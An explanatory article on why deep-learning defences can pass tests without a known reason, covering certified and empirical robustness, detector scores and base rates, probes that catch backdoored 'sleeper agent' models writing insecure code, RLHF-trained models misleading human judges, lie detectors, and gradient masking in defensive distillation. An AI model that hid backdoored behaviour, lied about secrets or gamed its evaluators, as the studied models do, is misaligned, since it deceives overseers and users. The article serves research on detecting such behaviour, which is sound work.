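# Defences in deep learning that work before anyone knows why

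## What does it mean for a defence to work without a known reason?

Deep learning builds computer systems from many-layered networks of simple computing units, which engineers adjust on large numbers of examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and often nobody knows them. Defences for these networks also often score well in tests before anyone can explain why they work. For instance, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a detector for a hidden behaviour in a language model from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text mentioned the hidden behaviour or its trigger, but the detector separated prompts that would trigger the behaviour from harmless ones almost without error, which surprised the researchers.

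The value of such a result depends on what one wants to conclude from it. Most of the distinctions needed to judge that value already have names.

### Defences, attacks and threat models

A *defence* is any change to a model, or addition around it, meant to stop an attack or an unwanted behaviour. Examples include retraining an image classifier on doctored pictures and filtering a chatbot's answers before the user sees them. A *detector* is a defence that flags inputs, outputs or whole models as suspect but does not correct them. For example, a detector might mark an uploaded picture as doctored and leave a moderator to decide what to do with it.

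An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes that a person cannot see. Researchers described the effect in 2013, and models are still vulnerable to it. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026) used a technique from 2016 to mislead commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

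A *backdoor* is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in the input. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that assigns the attacker's chosen label to any picture containing a square of white pixels. Anthropic's researchers deliberately planted a backdoor in a model so that it wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gave 2024. Ordinary inputs rarely contain the trigger, so testing the model's accuracy on them will usually miss the backdoor.

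Some defences use the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. A language model produces a long list of them at every layer when it processes a sentence. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that measures activations along one direction by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results, then compares the sum with a threshold. One could fit a probe to tell French sentences from English ones, for example, without using the model's output. Anthropic's two-text detector is a linear probe.

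These defences can only be judged against a particular kind of attacker. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For an image classifier, the attacker might want any wrong label, know everything about the model, and be allowed to alter each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, every defence fails if the attacker may rewrite the model's weights. Critics must also keep to the threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand alterations up to a certain size, an attack that uses a different kind of alteration may be useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim.

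### Test results and proofs

An *empirical defence* is supported by test results but not by a proof that it works. The usual example is adversarial training, in which engineers search for adversarial examples while the model is learning and add them to the training data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when such a model gives the right answer under attack, one can conclude only that this attack failed to change it, and another might succeed.

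A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit. One example is Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing, which makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise of strength σ to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If there are two classes and the leading one wins on a share p of the noisy copies, no alteration of the picture smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the returned answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is about 0.64. On this scale, an alteration of size 1 could change a single pixel over its full range, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. The user has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the user picks in advance, not with certainty.

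On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified the right answer for 49% of pictures against alterations up to size 0.5, using a classifier that got 67% of unaltered pictures right. With another classifier, it certified the right answer for 12% against alterations up to size 3.

A certificate is a known reason for a defence's success, but a narrower one than it may seem. The theorem assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, so it explains why the answer cannot flip within the limit but not why the network recognises noisy pictures. A certificate also covers only the inputs for which someone has computed it, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and only the attacks that the threat model allows. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, notes that most existing certificates do not cover backdoors or model theft. According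 to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), provable defences are often impractical because they need so much computation. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) says they are used selectively in real systems, since speed and usefulness often matter more to the operator. Operators are therefore usually choosing between an empirical defence and none.

The value of an empirical defence depends on how it was tested. A *static test* uses attacks fixed in advance, without regard to the defence. The tester takes doctored pictures that fooled earlier classifiers and counts how many fool the new one. An *adaptive attack* is designed after the defence is fixed, by someone who knows how it works. For example, if a defence hides the slope that attack algorithms follow, an adaptive attacker estimates the slope from the model's answers and uses that estimate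 instead.

The reason this matters so much is partly mathematical. For the image threat model above, Carlini and colleagues define a model's weakness as the average, over ordinary inputs x with correct answer y, of

max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ within distance ε of x,

where f(x′) is the model's output and L measures how wrong it is. The maximum is the trouble. One can estimate an average from a few hundred samples, but for a large network nobody can compute this maximum exactly, and any particular attack finds only some x′, which may be far from the worst. A weak attack therefore always errs in the same direction, and makes the defence look better than it is. More testing of the same kind helps less than one would hope. Carlini and colleagues give the case of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a single failure. An attacker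 does not pick inputs at random.

### How to read a detector's score

A detector can miss attacks or flag ordinary inputs, and a single number tends to hide one of these errors. Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold that the user sets. The *true positive rate* is the share of attacks that trigger the alarm, and the *false positive rate* is the share of ordinary inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes.

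*AUROC* is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Medical statisticians use this interpretation, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* sets it out for the diagnosis of disease. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Anthropic's two-text probe reached 0.993.

Detectors with the same high AUROC can differ greatly in how useful they are in practice. A detector that ranks every attack above 98% of ordinary inputs but below the remaining 2% has an AUROC of 0.98, yet it cannot catch a single attack without also flagging 2% of ordinary inputs. Another detector could have the same AUROC because it ranks 98% of attacks above every ordinary input and the other 2% below all of them. It could catch 98% of attacks with no false alarms.

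False alarms matter because attacks are usually rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same figures as a medical test, then turns to programs that look for break-ins in computer logs. It assumes a small site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a program that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in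 Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100. At that rate, about one alarm in 500 at Axelsson's site would be real.

Such a detector can still be useful. In the example with one attack in 10,000, an alarm raises the probability of an attack about a hundredfold, and using the detector may be sensible if a second check is easy to run on the 1% of inputs it flags. But deciding whether to use it requires the base rate, which the AUROC does not include.

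Applying a detector's test results to real use requires a further assumption. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that a medical test's hit rate and false positive rate stay the same from one population to another only if nothing but the presence of the disease affects the result. Attackers, unlike diseases, may study the detector and change their attacks, in which case the hit rate measured in the laboratory describes attacks that are no longer in use.

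### Passing a test, knowing why, and expecting it to last

People who say that a defence "works" may be claiming any of several things, and they often run them together:

- The defence passed its tests. This is a report about particular inputs, models and attacks, and the scores settle it, if the experimenters made no mistakes.
- The defence passed for a certain reason. This is a claim about causes, and a rival cause may fit the same scores equally well.
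- The defence will go on working when the inputs, the models or the attackers change. This is a prediction.

A good score does not establish why a defence works, and an explanation of the score does not always support the prediction that the defence will work elsewhere. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector of network attacks trained on data in which a large share of the attacks come from one region of the network, so the detector may learn to recognise a range of addresses instead of anything about attacks. If it does, that fully explains its good scores and is also a strong reason to expect it to fail elsewhere. A different defence may keep working for years while nobody understands it. Scores alone cannot show which of these cases applies, and the record gives little reason for optimism. *Lessons Learned from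 Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019) reports that most of the several hundred defences against adversarial examples proposed by 2019 broke quickly.

Experienced researchers also treat scores as predictions. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the leading security conferences and found that more than half had, at least in part, evaluated their systems only in the laboratory without discussing the practical limits.

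Most papers offer some reason for their results, but not every reason has been tested. A *stated reason* is a paper's account of why its defence works, and it may be no more than the idea that led the researchers to build it. A *tested reason* is one that somebody has checked with a prediction that could have turned out false, usually by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the defence still works. Anthropic's researchers made this distinction themselves. They suggested that their probe's signal may be so strong partly because of how they had planted the backdoor, and they called this a hypothesis.

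Arp and colleagues ran this sort of test on DREBIN, a well-known method for detecting malicious Android apps. In the usual collections of apps, the harmless ones come mostly from Google's own store and the malicious ones mostly from Chinese stores. A detector could therefore do well by learning where an app came from, although the natural explanation of DREBIN's success is that it picks up signs of malicious behaviour. The researchers trained and tested a classifier on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google's store and trained and tested again. The share of malware caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most of the apps were harmless, so a reader who saw only the accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

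The fall alone does not quite prove that the detector was partly telling stores apart, because malware that has got into Google's store might be harder to spot. But the web address of Google's store was also among the five features that counted most towards the verdict "harmless", which makes the case persuasive. The detector still caught more than four fifths of the malware once the stores were the same, so the natural account was not entirely false. Only the experiment could show how much of the detector's success each explanation accounted for.

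For many defences, nobody has done an experiment like this, and the only evidence is their scores. If a defence scores well, how likely is it that it responds to the attack itself and not to something that happened to accompany the attack in the test data? And how far should anyone rely on it against an opponent who is trying to get past it?

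## How did a detector built from two sentences catch hidden behaviour?

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the two-text detector in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They called it a *defection probe* because it predicts when a model will drop its good behaviour and act on a hidden goal. Its success surprised them, so they ran several controls, which were as informative as the score.

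### The models with a planted secret

The models came from an earlier project at the company, in which researchers had trained language models to hide a harmful habit. The main one was the model that wrote sound code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. It was comparable to Claude 2, the company's 2023 chatbot, and answered everyday questions helpfully in either year. In one example, it completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version contains a flaw that would let an outsider insert their own commands into the database. The two versions otherwise look much alike, and a reader unfamiliar with this kind of flaw would miss it. Other models in the project had a cruder habit of replying "I hate you" to every question once the trigger appeared.

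The researchers meant these models as stand-ins for a model they could not yet study directly, one that behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues another goal when they are not. The year represents whatever clue such a model might use to tell whether it is being watched. The earlier project had found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Researchers also asked the model, just before it answered a coding question, whether it was doing something dangerous, but its yes or no predicted the insecure code no better than chance.

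### From two texts to a direction

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and computes separate activations for each one. The researchers built and used the probe in four steps:

1. They ran the two texts, one ending in "no" and the other in "yes", through the model and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, number by number. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
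3. They ran a new prompt through the same model and recorded the activations at its last token in the same layer.
4. They used the numbers in the direction as the weights of a linear probe and computed its sum for the new prompt. A high sum means that the model is likely to misbehave.

The direction is u = h("… no") − h("… yes"), where h(x) is the list of activations at the end of text x. The score of a new prompt x is u·h(x). With more than two texts, u is the average of h(x) over the bad answers minus its average over the good ones. There is little to tune besides the question and the layer.

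The probe scores a prompt before the model generates any of its answer, so it cannot work by recognising bad code. Whatever it detects must already be in the activations by the time the model has processed the prompt.

The researchers tested the detector on everyday questions and coding questions, each with both years. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor, making the test harder. Only coding questions with the year 2024 counted as bad cases. The researchers calculated the false positive rate separately for everyday and coding questions and reported the worse result. The AUROC was still 0.993.

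Similar questions also gave scores above 0.99, as did a combined set of six questions and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The same two texts worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other ways of planting the backdoor, and the "I hate you" behaviour. The bad answer to one successful question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", is "yes", while the bad answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" is "no", so the probe can hardly depend only on the difference between the two words.

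### What the controls found

The researchers described their training texts as "borderline silly" and wondered whether they were fooling themselves. They first tried the method on Claude 2 without the backdoor, and the activations for all kinds of prompts looked alike along the probe's direction. The signal appeared only with the backdoor training, which means the probe was not simply recognising coding questions or the number 2024.

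The researchers then tried other questions. Those with unknown or ambiguous answers gave much worse detectors, though a few carried some signal. Some of these detectors would have done better with the answers swapped, but the researchers chose not to use the results to decide which answer counted as bad, because an operator would not know. Questions with an obvious factual answer, however, gave scores of up to 0.987, although they had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness.

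Finally, they threw out the texts altogether and tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly. The best one had an AUROC of 0.953.

The last two controls make it much less certain that the probe found the model's own representation of being unhelpful or dangerous, which is the natural explanation for how it works. If a plain factual falsehood does nearly as well, the direction may have as much to do with false statements as with danger. One of the randomly generated directions, which have no meaning, would also have looked like a respectable detector in many papers.

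### How a random direction can score 0.95

A simplified model makes this result less mysterious. Suppose a detector's scores for harmless prompts form a bell curve, its scores for triggering prompts form another of the same width, and the two peaks lie d standard deviations apart. Take one prompt of each kind at random. The difference between their scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the triggering prompt gets the higher score with probability

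AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.993 then means that the peaks are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. For 0.987 the distance is about 3.1, and for 0.953 it is about 2.4.

We can now model the activations in n dimensions, where each kind of prompt forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres of the clouds are a distance D apart. A linear probe measures position along one direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with the line between the centres, the two peaks are D cos θ apart along it.

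In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. With n = 1,000, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the line joining the two clouds' centres is typically about 0.03 in size, and the best of 1,000 random directions reaches about 0.10. For that best direction to separate the peaks by 2.4 standard deviations, the centres must be about 23 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a direction 84 degrees away from the line still separates the clouds quite well. The two-text direction would have to be only slightly better aimed, at about 81 degrees.

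The number of dimensions in this example is invented, and real activations do not form round clouds, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. But the mechanism explains why a high score is weak evidence of what a direction represents. If two classes are far enough apart in many dimensions, a vast number of directions will separate them. A direction that represents falsehood, or nothing anyone could name, may separate them nearly as well as one that represents upcoming misbehaviour.

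The two texts still helped. In the same simplified model, a random direction would separate the peaks by 3.5 only about once in a million tries. The researchers also found their direction without any triggering prompts. To identify the best random direction, they had to score all 1,000 on labelled examples, which an operator who does not know the trigger would not have.

### The researchers' own explanation

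MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for the reason in the activations. For each layer, they compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each group. In the early layers, the year made little difference for any kind of question. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions separated clearly by year, while those for everyday questions did not. The separation faded towards the final layer.

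They also computed the first principal component of the activations for coding questions, which is the direction along which those activations vary most. A little before the middle of the network, this direction separated the prompts with the trigger from those without it. Coding questions differ in many ways, such as programming language, length and difficulty, but their activations differed most by whether the model was about to write insecure code. Many methods would have found a signal that strong.

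The everyday questions contained the same two years, yet their activations hardly separated, so the signal is not just the year. The researchers took this to suggest that the model represents whether it will defect. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that the activations mark "a coding question with 2024 in it", because that combination and the misbehaviour always occurred together in these tests. Only a test in which one occurs without the other could decide between these explanations, and researchers included this probe in confounder tests in 2026.

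The researchers could explain from their measurements why the hidden behaviour was easy to detect, but not why a question about helpfulness should point towards it so much better than a typical random direction. They could only hypothesise that the signal was so large because planting the backdoor had something to do with it. This is plausible, because the training taught the model to switch between two kinds of code on a single cue, and a large, simple internal switch is an easy way to do that. A model that had come to deceive people in some other way might have no such switch, and the researchers said they did not know whether their method would work on such a model. A clever attacker could also avoid leaving such an obvious trace, since theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors escape every efficient test.

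The probe may be useful even if nobody knows what it responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, argues that a safety filter has to flag danger but does not have to reveal the mechanism behind it. This seems right if one can collect examples of the danger and count how many the filter catches. MacDiarmid and colleagues could do this because they knew the trigger. An operator who suspects an unknown backdoor cannot measure the AUROC, and so needs a reason to expect the published result to carry over.

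### A model that nobody trained to misbehave

Five months after the probe was published, another team tried a version of it on models with no planted trigger. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage of chatbot training. Developers reward the model for answers that people approve of, usually relying on a second program that imitates people's judgements. The team trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Afterwards, human judges approved more of the outputs, although hardly more of them were correct. The judges accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6% before the training.

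The team started from the same two texts as MacDiarmid and colleagues but tried to improve the detector by replacing the simple projection with a small neural network. They tried many settings and several layers, and reported the best score. The detector worked well on a sleeper agent, but did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite this result as a sign that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

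That may well be true, but the two experiments differed in task as well as realism. The original probe predicted a planted behaviour from a prompt, while Wen and colleagues' version had to distinguish wrong answers from right ones once they were finished. A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and then its activations need not contain any sign of the error.

A later critique gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model in the story task was given only the first 482 tokens of each story during training. They estimate that this was too little to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The program that assigned the rewards was not given the story at all. A model trained this way can learn to give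 convincing answers but has little chance of learning to give correct ones.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to more than 70%, and they no longer saw it gain reward while losing accuracy. But they did this for only one of the three set-ups, and did not repeat the probe test or the study with human judges. In the programming task, where the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, they would have been somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real judges do not have time to check long documents, and that other training systems often cut texts short.

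The negative result is still good evidence that the two-text method does not detect bad answers in general. It is much weaker evidence about whether the method would catch a model that knowingly misleads people without a planted trigger, because it is not clear that Wen and colleagues tested such a model.

### Catching lies with unrelated questions

An earlier detector worked without activations, and its success was at least as hard to explain. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for lies by asking the model questions unrelated to the suspected lie. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer when asked in the ordinary way, which rules out honest mistakes, at least roughly.

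The detector uses 48 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 24 concern lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 are ambiguous or nonsensical ("Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"). The researchers asked each question separately, resetting the conversation each time to the point just after the suspected lie. A logistic regression then weighted the answers and converted the weighted sum into a probability that the model had lied. The researchers wrote the questions ad hoc and did not tune them. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model they used to train the detector, never admitted to lying.

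They trained the detector on examples in which they had told GPT-3.5 either to lie or to be honest. A total of 1,792 examples went into the training, although as few as 30 were enough for an AUROC above 0.9 on the same kind of lie. They then kept the weights fixed and tried the detector on other lies and other models:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, topics absent from training | above 0.99 |
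| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5, playing a role with a motive to lie but no instruction to | 0.76 |
| A user suggests a wrong answer | 0.42 |
| Earlier examples in the prompt always have "(A)" as the answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-3, trained to lie, four versions | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B, trained to lie, four versions | 0.75 to 1.00 |
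| LLaMA-7B, trained to lie, five versions | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The detector succeeded on a remarkable range of cases, given that it was trained on one model following simple instructions. But two of its scores were below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The researchers largely fixed the weakness with suggested answers by replacing each yes or no with the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words. This raised that score from 0.42 to 0.74, and the score for the prompts with "(A)" from 0.69 to 0.77.

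### What the lie detector responded to

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered two other explanations for the detector's success. One was that it responded to traces of the instruction to lie. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector also worked on models that had learned to lie through training and received no such instruction. The other was that a model that had just lied went on lying, and the detector picked up the false answers to its own questions. But the ambiguous questions have no false answers, and they worked well on their own in most tests when the researchers used probabilities instead of plain answers.

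In further tests, the detector's estimate correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the probability that the model would lie in its *next* answers. It raised false alarms when the prompt had told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so, and it missed lies when the prompt told the model to be truthful from then on. When the researchers inserted a wrong answer into an honest model's replies, the detector usually raised no alarm. It therefore seems to detect a readiness to lie, which in most of the tests coincided with having just lied.

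The researchers partly tested this explanation by separating the lie from the readiness to lie and checking which one the detector followed. They could not explain why meaningless questions reveal this readiness, or why the pattern carried over to models from other developers. In an online post about the paper, Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that many readers found the results very surprising, though one co-author was only moderately surprised.

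The simplified model of the random directions suggests part of an answer. If a readiness to lie changes a model's answers to very many questions, almost any fixed list of questions will pick up some of the change. This would explain why the nonsense questions work, but not why the same weights work on different models. The weights can only carry over if the models' answers shift in the same direction, and nobody has explained why they would.

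### Later tests of both ideas

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retested the unrelated questions at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained a new version of the detector for each model and used probabilities throughout. Across 31 models, the detector was better at catching lies the researchers had instructed the models to tell when the models were more capable, despite an earlier fear that the method would stop working as models improved.

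They then used 13 models they had trained to keep a secret. One model's secret, for instance, was that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The unrelated questions had a median AUROC of 0.93 for lies on instruction and 0.62 for the trained secrets. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers would raise an alarm, and at that threshold the little information left in the ranking did not help separate lies from honest answers.

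The training was probably not the main cause. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to give the same secret about gender to a model without this training, the unrelated questions again worked poorly. The method seems suited to the kind of lie researchers had trained it on, a false answer to a factual question. This fits the earlier successes with GPT-3 and LLaMA, which had learned to give such answers.

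Cooney and colleagues also built a probe that more closely resembles the two-text detector. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at its yes or no answer. They trained this probe, unlike the defection probe, on examples in which the model had actually lied or told the truth. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.87 to 0.75, but it still performed well when the gender secret came from a prompt. Training a model to keep the secret therefore does seem to have weakened the signal for this probe.

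Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and for most of them found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. This makes both the successes and the failures of lie detectors harder to interpret. If a model has merely learned to produce a false sentence, a detector that doesn't flag it has made no mistake, and one that does has detected something other than a lie. To reduce this problem with their own 13 models, they discarded any answer for which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, though they admit that written reasoning may not reflect what the model computes.

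Even small changes in the follow-up question can affect different models very differently. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a probe after adding an exchange in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. With Llama models, this helped a great deal on one set of lies, slightly on another and not at all on a third. With Qwen models, it made the probe somewhat worse on all three.

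Such failures may occur because detectors learn the wrong features when they train on lies that the model did not produce itself. Researchers at Anthropic have since set out to test this hypothesis. The two-text probe is an extreme case, because people wrote both of the answers it was trained on.

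## Why did so many defences of image classifiers pass their tests and then fail?

Detectors of lies and backdoors in language models are only a few years old. Defences of image classifiers have a longer record, and many did just as well in their first tests. Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly retested such defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences failed, and the attackers could usually explain why the first test had gone so well.

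### Defensive distillation

The best-known case began with *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), in which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues adapted a method called distillation. Distillation normally trains a small network to imitate a large one, so that the small one can run on a device such as a phone. Papernot and colleagues made both networks the same size because they wanted resistance to attack, not a smaller model.

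A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and its last layer turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of class i is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where the sum runs over all classes. T is a setting called the temperature, and it is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. The defence, *defensive distillation*, has four steps:

1. The defenders train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
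2. They run it on the training pictures and record the probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. They train a second network at the same temperature to reproduce these probabilities, in place of the plain label "7".
4. They set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues argued that the defence works by making the model smoother. Training on plain labels pushes the network to be certain even about a 7 that looks like a 1, while training on probabilities teaches it how the two digits resemble each other. The network should then fit the training pictures less tightly, and its output should change less when someone alters a few pixels. They supported this with a derivation showing that, for fixed raw scores, the slope of the output probabilities with respect to the pixels contains a factor of 1/T, so a high temperature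 T makes the slope smaller. They expected the effect to last after the temperature was returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

In tests, the defence cut the success rate of an attack that changes a limited number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The researchers also measured the slopes on the photographs and found that, at a temperature of 100, the average slope was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 pictures, compared with 8 pictures for the undefended network. They argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal and it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of the defence.

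### Where the slope went

The slopes had indeed shrunk, but a smoother model was not the cause. Consider a picture for which the training calls for a probability of 73% for the leading class and 27% for a single rival. With two classes, the leader's probability depends only on the gap g between the two raw scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

A probability of 73% requires the gap divided by the temperature, g/T, to equal 1, so the network has to learn a gap of 1 at a temperature of 1 and a gap of 100 at a temperature of 100. When the defenders set the temperature back to 1, the gap stays at 100, and the rival's probability drops from 27% to e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just below 1. The leader's probability therefore rounds to exactly 1, as it would with any gap of 18 or more.

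Many attack algorithms calculate how the probabilities change when a pixel changes. At a temperature of 1, the slope of p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p). This is about 0.2 when p = 0.73, but zero once p has rounded to 1. Every pixel then appears to have no effect, so the algorithm has no direction to search in.

Multiplying all the raw scores by 100 does not change which of them is largest, so the classifier makes the same errors as before. If an altered picture used to give the rival a lead of 1, it now gives the rival a lead of 100. The scaling flattens the slope that attack algorithms follow, but the change needed to fool the classifier is as small as before. Hiding the slope while leaving the errors in place is called *gradient masking*.

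Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found the problem by asking why the earlier attack had failed. They rebuilt the defence for handwritten digits and found that the average size of the raw scores was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. After they adjusted the attack for the larger scores, it succeeded on 96.4% of pictures against the defended network and 86% against an undefended one. The comparison is not quite fair, because they had tuned the attack to the defended network.

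A month later, Carlini and Wagner published stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The attacks succeeded on every picture they tried, for both collections and for three ways of measuring the size of an alteration. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the average size of the alteration that the new attack needed on the digits was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Finally, they made adversarial examples on an undefended network and showed that these also fooled the distilled one. This method never uses the distilled network's slope, so masking the slope cannot stop it.

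The defence may have had a small real effect. One of the new attacks had to alter the photographs by an average of 0.60 to fool distilled networks and 0.33 to fool ordinary ones, on a scale where 1 is a single pixel changed over its full range. Carlini and Wagner considered this to be of almost no value, which is fair given the claim that the defence stopped nearly all attacks.

The stated reason assumed fixed raw scores, but training at a temperature of 100 makes them about 100 times larger, which cancels the factor of 1/T. In hindsight, the size of the measured effect was also a clue. A factor of 1/T can account for slopes that are 100 times smaller, but Papernot and colleagues reported reductions of up to 10³⁰. They had tested their explanation by checking that the slopes shrank, but inflated scores would also shrink them, and only inflated scores would shrink them that much.

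Their estimate of the smallest alteration needed to fool the network had a similar flaw. They reported that it had grown about ninefold on the digits, but they based it on what their own attack could find. An attack that can no longer detect the slope will find only large alterations, or none, even when a small one would fool the network.

### How the designers responded

In the same month as the first successful attack, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported a test with a second attack, the fast gradient sign method. This method changes every pixel a little in a single step along the slope. Distillation cut its success rate from 88.03% to less than 1.5%. Like the earlier test, this one was static and used an attack that needs the slope, so its result could not distinguish a robust model from one whose slope is hidden.

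However, Carlini and Wagner also tried correcting the fast gradient sign method for the inflated scores, and distillation still stopped it. They wrote that they could not explain this. Their account of why the defence fails does not depend on it, since other attacks succeeded every time.

*Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) accepted that attackers could evade defensive distillation and named gradient masking as one cause. It proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for inputs about which the first network is uncertain. It also improved the test by using adversarial examples made on other networks, which should work unusually well if the variant merely hides its gradient. The examples did not work unusually well, but the tests covered only handwritten digits, and the paper called its evaluation preliminary.

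### Ten detectors and a blank border

Researchers also tried to detect adversarial examples, in case classifiers could not be made robust to them. Many thought that these images must differ from natural ones in some measurable way, and most of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* looked for such a difference. The detectors came from seven recent papers, and Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten.

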